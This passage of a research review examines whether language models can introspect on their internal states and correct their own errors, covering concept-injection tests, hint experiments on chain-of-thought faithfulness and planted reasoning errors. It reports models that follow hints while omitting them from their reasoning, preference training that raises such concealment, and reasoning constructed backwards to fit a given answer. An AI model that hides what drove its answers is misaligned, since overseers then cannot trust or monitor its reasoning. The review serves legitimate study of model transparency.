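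4. A trial counts as a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly.

The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so nobody could detect an injection from the prompt alone. If a model correctly says "yes" before its reply shows any trace of bread, the injected concept, it must be using its activations, which would count as privileged access.

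Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the publicly released models falsely reported a thought in 100 trials. Lindsey also injected the same patterns before unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often, so the patterns were not simply making it more agreeable.

In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. In another, it first denied any injected thought, then wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and changed its answer to yes. It corrected its wrong self-report using the word it had just written, which a reader could also have done. Lindsey's rule about the order of the reply excludes such cases.

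A second experiment comes closer to ordinary error detection. Lindsey asked models to say which word came to mind as they read a sentence, but replaced the reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations over the original sentence, before the reply. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" only after the reply, had no such effect.

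The model's judgment of the word changed when Lindsey altered an earlier internal state, so the model was apparently comparing the word with that state. This comparison is a simple internal error signal. It can mark a word as unintended, but it would not reveal a mistake that the model had intended to write.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%. But the models named the right concept in at most 13.9% and 12.9% of trials, respectively.

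The models' wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Nearly three-quarters of Qwen's were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. A guess may be right because an injected pattern for bread, for example, makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question.

In one test, researchers replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the name of the concept they were about to inject. In Qwen, this hint raised correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8% at the layer where it helped most. The largest gain in detection was smaller, from 22.7% to 34.1%. Because the hint helped naming more than detection, the two abilities seem to be at least partly separate.

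The detection rates probably overstate how often the models detect injected thoughts. At many layers, an injected model was just as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought, which suggests that injected models tend to say yes to questions of this kind. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen said in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands. At the best layers, the models reported injected thoughts more often than they made any of these false claims, so they have some real sensitivity to the injections. The models gave no false alarms without an injection, but with only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true rate could still be several per cent.

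In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that models may be detecting oddness in general. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nothing was injected into its activations. Four models often classified these trials as injections, even after instructions explained the difference.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an earlier kind of test, in which researchers labelled sentences according to a model's activations. The sentences described actions such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. After seeing some labelled examples, the model labelled new sentences well, which seemed to show that it could read its own activations. But simple classifiers that used only the input words did as well or better. A test of this kind can show privileged access only if the labels can't be predicted from the text.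 When Singh and colleagues derived labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label.

Singh and colleagues accept that injection tests, unlike the labelling tests, require privileged access. But they say introspection also requires the model to represent its own state *as* its own state. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large could pass the injection test without representing anything as its own state.

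That is a reasonable objection to calling the ability self-awareness, but it matters less for correction. An alarm that responds to unusual activations gives the model information that a reader of the prompt lacks. A system might use that information to stop and check, though the alarm would not identify what to fix.

### How the reports arise

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the parts of Gemma 3 27B that produce these reports. Some components push the model to answer "no" by default. Earlier components respond to an injected pattern and suppress this default, which allows the model to say "yes". Different concepts activate different early components, but these act on the same set of "no" components. Largely separate components in later layers name the concept. This explains how a model could report a disturbance without identifying it.

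Models that have only learned to predict text cannot tell whether a thought is present. At that stage, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared during preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Training on good replies alone did not produce it.

Later training can hide what a model detects. Training models to refuse some requests seems to discourage them from saying that they have thoughts at all. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the activation pattern that drives refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, adding one small set of trained numbers to the network raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts left out of the training, with no increase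 in false alarms. A model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to that state.

Asking *where* a change occurred avoids the problem of models answering yes too readily. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or nowhere, and asked three models to give the position or answer "none". In this test, privileged access means finding the right position when the text gives no clue to it. The models' average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66%, compared with 10% for guessing. But the study used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, and the models reported a position in 11% to 37% of trials without an injection.

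Zou and colleagues then looked at attention heads, which move information from one token to another. One group of heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it gave. When the researchers redirected those later heads towards a different word, the models most often reported that word's position, although the injection had not moved. So a self-report has its own causal path and can become wrong while the state it describes stays the same.

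Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared what a model reports with what its activations contain. They altered OLMo 3 32B's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the activations just before the model answered. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing. Much later in training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

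The model had therefore carried the information long before it could report it. But the information was easy to find, which makes the model's eventual success less impressive. The injected pattern was four times the size of a typical activation, and a probe could locate it in 37.2% of trials even in an untrained network. The result also depended heavily on the layer. When Rubin and colleagues injected the pattern a few layers later, the fully pretrained model was right only 37.7% of the time. They argue that a model could use such an obvious trace without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

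### Predicting their own behaviour

Injected patterns are artificial, so some researchers instead test whether models can predict their own behaviour in normal use. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to make the same predictions from examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. A model with privileged access to itself would have this advantage even over an outsider that had seen plenty of its behaviour.

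Naphade and colleagues looked for the same advantage in models without special training. In one task, a model had to predict, without writing out any reasoning, a particular word in the reply it would give to a prompt. In another, it had to predict which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. Across four tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, but even the most accurate model on the word task, Llama 3.3 70B, got only 60.4% right.

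A model could predict its own behavior well without introspection. Lindsey notes that other researchers found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and no model is more similar to a given model than itself. A person might likewise guess an identical twin's choices without observing anything inside the twin. Even a model that could predict every one of its wrong answers would need some sign that they were wrong to correct them.

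### Training models to introspect

Training can improve some self-reports. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes training small Llama models to report which sentence contains an injected concept and what the concept is. According to Rubin and colleagues, this kind of training makes models better at finding the sentence.

A model can learn to give accurate reports without learning to base them on the state they describe. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report low-level internal quantities, such as how active a single unit of the network was on a given word. After ordinary training, the reports matched the true values closely, even on new text. The researchers then overwrote the true value while the model was running. The reports hardly followed the change, except for units in early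 layers, and there mainly on words near the question. The models had learned to infer the value from other information.

When Tang and colleagues included overwritten values in the training, the models' reports followed the real value much more often and became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. But models trained to report on some units or layers could not report on others. The models had therefore learned to report particular internal values, which falls far short of a general ability to inspect themselves.

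Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, describe a model that gave accurate self-reports without any training in self-report. They trained the 32-billion-parameter model to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One character, for example, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training data contained only choices and never stated these preferences. They then compared the preferences implied by the model's choices with those it reported in a separate conversation.

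| Stage of training | Match between choices and intended preferences | Match between choices and self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations, so 1 would be a perfect match. At the earlier stage, the model had already learned to choose well but could report little about how it was choosing. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately how they did it.

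Atkinson and colleagues think that how accurately a model reports its preferences depends on where the network stores what it has learned. In models that reported accurately, the same layers mattered most for choosing and for reporting. In the others, the preferences had their main effect in later layers, perhaps too late for the components that produce the reports to use them. Across the whole network, the overlap between choosing and reporting was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean both tasks relied on the same components in the same proportions.

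These experiments measured the accuracy of reports, not whether the models corrected more errors. Tang and colleagues mention self-correction only as a possible future use. The claim that introspection is useful for self-correction depends on whether models that report more accurately also correct more errors. Atkinson and colleagues have built much of what is needed to test this. They made 32 pairs of models in which both members chose well but only one reported its preferences accurately. Researchers could give both members a task in which their learned preferences lead to mistakes, and see which one corrects more of them. The accurate models started from a later stage of training, so the test would also have to rule out other benefits of that extra training.

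### Explaining a mistake after learning of it

Users who point out a model's error often ask why the model made it. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, studied the explanations six models gave when asked this. Three people, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written short answers to a question about happiness. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and cautious, and the 45-year-old's was about hockey tickets. Each model had to match the answers to the ages and say how confident it was. Lee then told the models the correct matches and asked what had led to their original choices.

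The table gives the models' accuracy and confidence when they saw the answers without any background. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. The last column covers three versions of the task and shows how many explanations contained "stereotype" or a related word.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
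| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, although it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate, but its explanations hardly ever mentioned stereotypes. How self-critical a model's explanations are seems to depend largely on its style rather than its error rate. DeepSeek also began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user.

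DeepSeek's diagnosis that it had relied on stereotypes may well have been correct, but it is not evidence of privileged access, because anyone who saw the three texts, the model's guesses and the real ages could have suggested the same thing. To test for such access, a researcher would have to change what the model relied on and see whether its explanation changed too.

The study did not directly test whether an accurate diagnosis helps a model correct its errors. Each session was separate, so nothing DeepSeek wrote in one could help it in the next, and Lee did not ask the models to try again after learning the truth. In one version of the task, though, Lee warned the models beforehand that writers may adapt their style to their readers, which is roughly what they would have learned from a good diagnosis. The warning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek's went from 23%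 to 18%, a difference that could be chance. Knowing about a likely source of error seems to help a model only if it can use that knowledge. Similarly, people who understood the rotated cursor still drifted off target. The study used only three texts, so the results may not hold for other judgments.

### How much access current models have

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems right, and access is probably even more limited for error correction. Most of the clearest successes involve disturbances that researchers inserted, some of them several times larger than normal activations, whereas an error such as a lost carry would be a small part of the network's ordinary processing. Of these cases,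 the addition of 36 and 59 is the closest to an ordinary calculation, and the model described its method incorrectly.

An inserted state can affect a model without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers injected a pattern for pain into a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could read it from the activations where the model formed its answer. The model could also learn to name the state without error. But when the researchers simply asked, it reported pain no more often than in comparable control trials, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

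Newer models may have better introspective access. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, generally did best, and labs have since released much stronger ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also suggests that models detect more than they report. So far, though, the evidence shows only that models can sometimes report that something unusual has happened in their processing, and occasionally where. That might serve as the internal error signal that the weak claim requires, but the strong claim requires far more.

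## Experiments that compare written reasoning with the answer it leads to

When Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added two numbers, it was explaining an answer it had already given. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it might be a better record of how an error arose. That depends on whether the text reveals what caused the answer, and on whether the text itself causes the answer or the model would have given the same one whatever it had written.

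Written reasoning may not fully show how an answer was reached. A pupil might copy 286 from a neighbour and then write out a sum that comes to 286, in which case the working played no part in producing the answer. Another pupil might copy only the first line of working and work out the rest from it. His working did produce his answer, but it doesn't show where the first line came from.

### Hints that models follow but don't mention

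Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what caused its answer by introducing a cause themselves. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of this test, in which researchers choose questions that a model answers correctly and add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the error, especially if the question is open-ended and the model is unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance. The model's score is the percentage of these switches in which its chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence. For example, a model that is misled 40 times and acknowledges the hint's influence in 10 of those cases scores 25%.

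*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the history of these tests. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that features of a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity.

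Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so models that reason in writing do not all have low disclosure rates. But the figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. That may be right, but a model can also mention a hint without acknowledging that it relied on it, and a final answer has less room for such details.

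Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on difficult science questions that they could already answer. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in the metadata. A complex hint gave a rule for working out a wrong answer, such as "(X + D) mod 4", where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing that by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which is option C.

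All eleven models followed simple hints, often without disclosing them. To allow for chance, Dhoot and colleagues took the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without disclosing it and subtracted the share on which it chose the same answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero in most models. Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but nearly always showed the calculation.

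This fits the argument by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that if a model can't do a calculation within a single run of the network, it has to write down the steps, where a reader can see them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the models also tended to write out calculations they could have done silently. Spelling out a hint may also have made the models less likely to act on it, which would help explain why they followed fewer complex hints.

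Dhoot and colleagues also tested four versions of the OLMo 3 model from successive stages of its training. After the stage in which it learned from examples of good reasoning, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that the metadata pointed to a different one, and chose that one instead. In one case it wrote that it would go with B, "but I'm not sure why". Here the model answered wrongly even though it had found the correct answer and accurately described what was drawing it away from it. After the next stage, preference training, it made fewer of these errors, following 15% of hints instead of 19%, but it concealed more of the hints it followed (57% instead of 43%). The two versions may also differ in other ways.

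Some researchers think these tests are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A detective who gets an anonymous tip may build a case from fingerprints and report only the fingerprints. Her report is incomplete, but the fingerprints may be what convinced her. A similar objection applied to the experiment with the stockings.

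In some cases, though, the model writes steps to fit an answer it already has. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a maths problem in which the prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The model's written reasoning presented an intermediate value of 0.8 as if the model had calculated it. When researchers traced the network's activity, they found that the model had worked backwards from 4 to a value that would produce it.

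Hint experiments usually end with the model's first answer, so they don't test the strong claim. To test it, researchers could ask a model that followed a hint without mentioning it to check its work, and see whether it corrects the answer while still attributing the error to something other than the hint.

### Training models to disclose what influenced them

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to state more reliably in their reasoning how hints influenced their answers. They ran a model on each question with and without a hint. A second model then read the reasoning from the hinted run and predicted what the first model would have answered without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence. The researchers then trained it on the rewrites that led to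 correct predictions.

Before training, the second model detected 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer to questions about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. The improvement extended to hints that were not in the training data if they favoured an answer, but it was much smaller for hints against an answer, such as a fake comment marking an option as incorrect. On a measure that combines detection with avoiding false alarms, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer and only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Similarly, Tang and colleagues' models could report only on the units and layers they had trained on.

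In one example, the training changed the model's written reasoning but not its answer. A woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b wrote that this was a minor matter and answered no. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable but that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and it again answered no.

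Hase and Potts designed their method to reward a model for accurately reporting what influences it, whether or not it gives a good answer. Accuracy on the questions typically changed by only one or two points, so a large gain in disclosure brought no comparable gain in correct answers. This counts against the idea that accurate self-reports automatically improve correction. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that they are useful, because nothing in the training encouraged the model to act on what it disclosed. A user can still benefit from the disclosure by discounting an answer when she reads that the model is deferring to her.

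In *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that can identify its own failures can use those diagnoses to correct them. They suggest that training for accurate self-description and training for self-improvement should help each other. But the doughnut case suggests that a model would need to learn separately how to correct the failures it identifies.

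Another kind of training targets reasoning that a model writes after its answer is settled. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) interrupted models after each step to demand an answer, and counted everything after the first correct one as "theater". They then trained models without rewarding solutions that a probe flagged as containing a lot of theater. With this filter, the share of flagged solutions on programming problems fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. Final accuracy was 18.3%, compared with 21.4% without the filter, although the filtered model reached a higher peak during training. On school mathematics, accuracy was higher with the filter (83.0% against 77.8%), but the probe had initially flagged only 0.6% of solutions, so removing theater can hardly explain the difference.

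The content of the later steps also matters for self-correction. A model wastes some effort when it checks an answer that is already right, but the same habit might catch an error on another problem. Parekh and Goyal distinguish when a model settles on an answer from whether its written steps caused that answer.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

Researchers can change a model's written reasoning to test whether it causes the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports experiments that inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. Qwen models nearly always complied, so the reasoning text can affect the answer. The models rarely disclosed this influence in their explanations. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it in 5.1% of cases when the inserted thought was extreme and 35.3% when it was plausible.

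In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in a model's reasoning. GPT-5 wrote the opening of a solution to each problem and stopped just after a calculation mistake. The model under test continued the reasoning as if it had written the opening itself, then gave a final answer. A program checked both the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer against the correct result.

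In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The error planted in the reasoning was 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 continued from there, found that 10 eggs were left, and concluded that Janet makes $20. In its final answer, however, it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7, that 9 eggs were left, and that she makes $18. It didn't mention that its reasoning had reached a different figure.

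On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer after wrong reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases. Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. The models corrected the error in the reasoning itself in under 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from another company, did so much more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of cases from MATH500, a harder set.

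Phan and colleagues considered two less interesting explanations. The models might have memorised the answers, since both sets of problems are public, so the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new names, numbers and settings. The models might also have ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again, so the researchers either hid the question, leaving the model only the reasoning to work from, or made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". In a further variant, they ended the reasoning immediately after the planted error. The table shows how often each model gave the right final answer after wrong reasoning.

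| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems | Question hidden | Answer refers to reasoning | Reasoning ends at the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 48.7% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 80.5% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 68.5% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 67.3% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 77.6% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 80.1% |

The rewritten problems are good evidence that the models weren't relying on memorised answers. The other tests show that the models weren't ignoring the written reasoning altogether, since with the question hidden they had to get the facts from it. But they could have taken only the facts and redone the arithmetic. The faulty reasoning about Janet's ducks still mentioned the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast and the four for muffins, which is enough to work out the answer again.

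The last column supports the same conclusion. When the models had no chance to build on the error, all four, including Qwen3-4B, recovered in most cases. Writing out the final answer seems to be a second attempt at the problem, which can succeed without any signal that the first was wrong.

In another variant, Phan and colleagues added the word "Wait" to prompt the model to reconsider. The models then openly fixed more of the errors on GSM8K. In one example, though, R1-32B wrote that something didn't seem right, repeated that Janet uses 6 eggs and sells 10, and confirmed its answer of $20. It then gave $18 as its final answer. The check missed the error because it reused the faulty line, but the final answer came from a fresh calculation that avoided it.

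### Errors that models make themselves

Hidden self-correction is much rarer when nobody plants the error. Phan and colleagues report that it occurred in at most 1.9% of unaltered problems. But this is a share of all problems, including the majority where the models reasoned correctly and had nothing to correct. It would be more useful to know how often wrong reasoning led to a right answer, which can be calculated from the paper's results for GSM8K.

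| Model | Wrong reasoning | Wrong reasoning, right answer | Share of wrong reasoning recovered | Right reasoning, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1% | 0.2% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| R1-8B | 17.5% | 1.9% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| R1-14B | 7.3% | 0.5% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| R1-32B | 5.5% | 0.5% | 9.1% | 0.5% |

For example, R1-8B's reasoning and answer were both wrong on 15.6% of problems, and its reasoning was wrong but its answer was right on 1.9%. Its recovery rate is therefore 1.9 / (15.6 + 1.9), or about 11%. On MATH500, the rates range from zero to about 9%, but the highest comes from just two problems.

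So models recover from their own wrong reasoning about 5% to 11% of the time on GSM8K, several times the rate the raw figures suggest but far below the rate for planted errors. R1-32B turned right reasoning into a wrong answer as often as it turned wrong reasoning into a right one (last column), so its hidden corrections brought no net gain.

Phan and colleagues conclude that models can criticise reasoning but don't apply this ability to their own unless someone injects an error. A simpler explanation is that the injected errors are easier to correct. GPT-5 planted them in calculations that the models can normally do, such as 3 + 4, so a second attempt usually succeeds. A model's own errors tend to occur on problems that are hard for it, where a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first.

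*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (2026) reports something similar for four older open models. Its main conclusion is that models fail to correct themselves while reasoning because they don't notice their errors. But the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the location of the error was known, so noticing errors was evidently not their only difficulty.

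### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also looked for an internal signal behind the recoveries from planted errors. For 1,000 problems, they compared two runs that both ended in the right answer, one after sound reasoning and one after reasoning with a planted error. They averaged the activations *h* over the words of each final answer and took the mean difference:

*v* = mean of (*h* after faulty reasoning − *h* after sound reasoning)

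They call *v* the critique vector. To interpret it, they worked out which words it makes a model more likely to write. For Qwen3-4B, these included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". For R1-32B, they included "Wait", "however" and a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually".

The researchers then added the vector to the models' activations, much as Lindsey did with the pattern for bread. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%. Subtracting the vector lowered it to just over 50%. Adding the vector also made all four models about two percentage points more accurate at finding the first error in written solutions to mathematics problems. A vector built from the word "wrong" had no consistent effect, so not every pattern associated with errors produces these effects.

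Altering an internal state changed the rate of correction, which is the kind of evidence the weak claim requires. But it is unclear what the vector represents. The activations come from the words of the corrected answer, so they may reflect that the model has just written 7 where its reasoning had 6. Phan and colleagues tried to rule out a related problem by training a probe on runs that all contained a planted error. The probe could distinguish between runs that recovered and runs that did not. However, a recovered answer contradicts the reasoning before it, while a wrong answer usually agrees with that reasoning, so the probe may have detected the contradiction after it appeared.

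The vector might also just make a model more inclined to disagree, which would help when researchers have planted errors. Adding it made Qwen3-4B somewhat more likely to find fault with correct solutions. On MATH500 without planted errors, it changed the four models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.4 points.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had less success with models' own errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they found activations that distinguished right from wrong reasoning very well, but steering the models with this signal did not fix the errors, and neither did three other interventions. The critique vector may therefore be better evidence of how models handle a simple mistake that someone else has inserted than of how they correct their own.

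### Harder tasks and errors that spread

Whether a model depends on its written reasoning seems to vary with how hard it finds the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took solutions that a model had got right, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. For example, a step might say that someone with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8. The researchers changed it to say that she buys 7 more and has 12. They distinguished three outcomes:

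- In **silent bypass**, the model carries on with 8 apples as if the changed step weren't there.
- In **open correction**, it points out that the problem says 3, not 7.
- In **error propagation**, it carries on with 12 apples and gets the wrong answer.

The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

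| Test | Accuracy without changes | Silent bypass | Open correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Errors spread more on tests that were harder for the model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Jia and Mu altered numbers on GSM8K and inserted false statements on the other two tests. So they also tried false statements on GSM8K, which led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases, and altered numbers in the multi-step arithmetic part of BIG-Bench Hard, which did so in 64.5%. Within MMLU, where the format never changes, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for the global facts category.

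Llama 3.1 8B showed the same overall pattern. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 let far fewer errors through, at most 16.8% on any of the three tests, which suggests that training a model to reason can make it less likely to follow a bad step. None of these models is large or recent. Jia and Mu also measured difficulty by each model's own accuracy, so a task that is hard for Gemma may be easy for a current model.

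The size of the planted error made little difference. In multi-step arithmetic, the error spread in 68.1% of cases when a number was off by one and in 64.5% when it was more than doubled. A rough estimate would catch the larger error more easily, so the models were apparently not checking their work that way.

On an easy problem, a model can probably get the next number without relying on what it has written. On a hard one, it needs its earlier steps, so a wrong step misleads it. This would explain why Phan and colleagues saw so many recoveries on school mathematics, and it fits Dhoot and colleagues' finding that complex hints usually leave a trace in the text. A chain of thought seems to be most informative about an answer when the model needs it most, and errors in it are then most harmful.

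Jia and Mu trained probes that predicted the three outcomes fairly well from Gemma's activations, but steering with a single pattern changed almost nothing. Steering with eight patterns at the strongest setting changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases of error propagation. These results are another reason for caution about the critique vector, although the two groups used different models and built their patterns differently.

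### Does a bypassed error count as corrected?

Silent bypass was hard to distinguish from open correction. Jia and Mu used a language model, Claude Haiku, to judge most of the unclear cases and tried four versions of its instructions. Depending on the version, between 4.0% and 89.2% of the cases without error propagation counted as silent bypass. The rate of error propagation didn't change, because it depends on whether the final answer is wrong.

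Two people then independently labelled 500 cases. They agreed with each other on 97.4% of them, but with the study's original labels on only 76%. They labelled 86 of 119 cases as bypass that the study had labelled as correction. Under the original instructions, the judge counted a model as correcting an error if it simply went on to use the right number. The true rates of open correction are therefore probably well below the 36.3% and 21.7% in the table.

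Part of this disagreement is about what correction means. In the apple example, a model that bypasses the changed step never adopts the figure of 12, so it has no wrong figure of its own to replace. Similarly, someone who reads "teh" as "the" without noticing the misprint understands the sentence and leaves the misprint on the page, but it would be odd to say that she had corrected anything.

The problem about Janet's ducks is a better example. The model's reasoning arrived at $20, but its final answer was $18, which is correct. The model therefore corrected its answer, though it never acknowledged doing so. It left the $20 uncorrected in its reasoning, so a program that takes its figures from there gets the wrong one, even though a user who reads only the final answer gets the right one.

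In such a case, the model repairs an error without visibly detecting or locating it, which is some evidence against the strong claim. But the lack of an explanation is weak evidence, because nobody prompted the model to explain why its reasoning had gone wrong. A more serious problem is that GPT-5 wrote the faulty line, so the tested model had no internal process behind the error to introspect on. A model may also treat a mistake it didn't make differently from its own. The recoveries from natural errors avoid this problem, but they are rare, and some may be luck.

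The weak claim depends mainly on whether the model registered the error at all. The steering results suggest that an internal signal sometimes contributes to the correction, at least for planted errors. Phan and colleagues could test this further by removing all the faulty reasoning before the model writes its final answer, to see whether it does just as well.

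## Models asked to correct themselves without outside feedback

If models could reliably find their own mistakes, a user would only have to ask them to check their answers. Several early papers reported that asking this improved the answers, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of the improvement came from information from outside the model.

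The earlier researchers had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so a model that was right the first time had no chance to change its answer. Under this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the correct answers weren't used, one round of review lowered its accuracy to 38.1%, and GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in the multiple-choice test often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to review its answer makes it more likely to switch to another option.

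In another of the early papers, the request for a revision described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description in the original prompt, first attempts at a constrained writing task scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Finding the error

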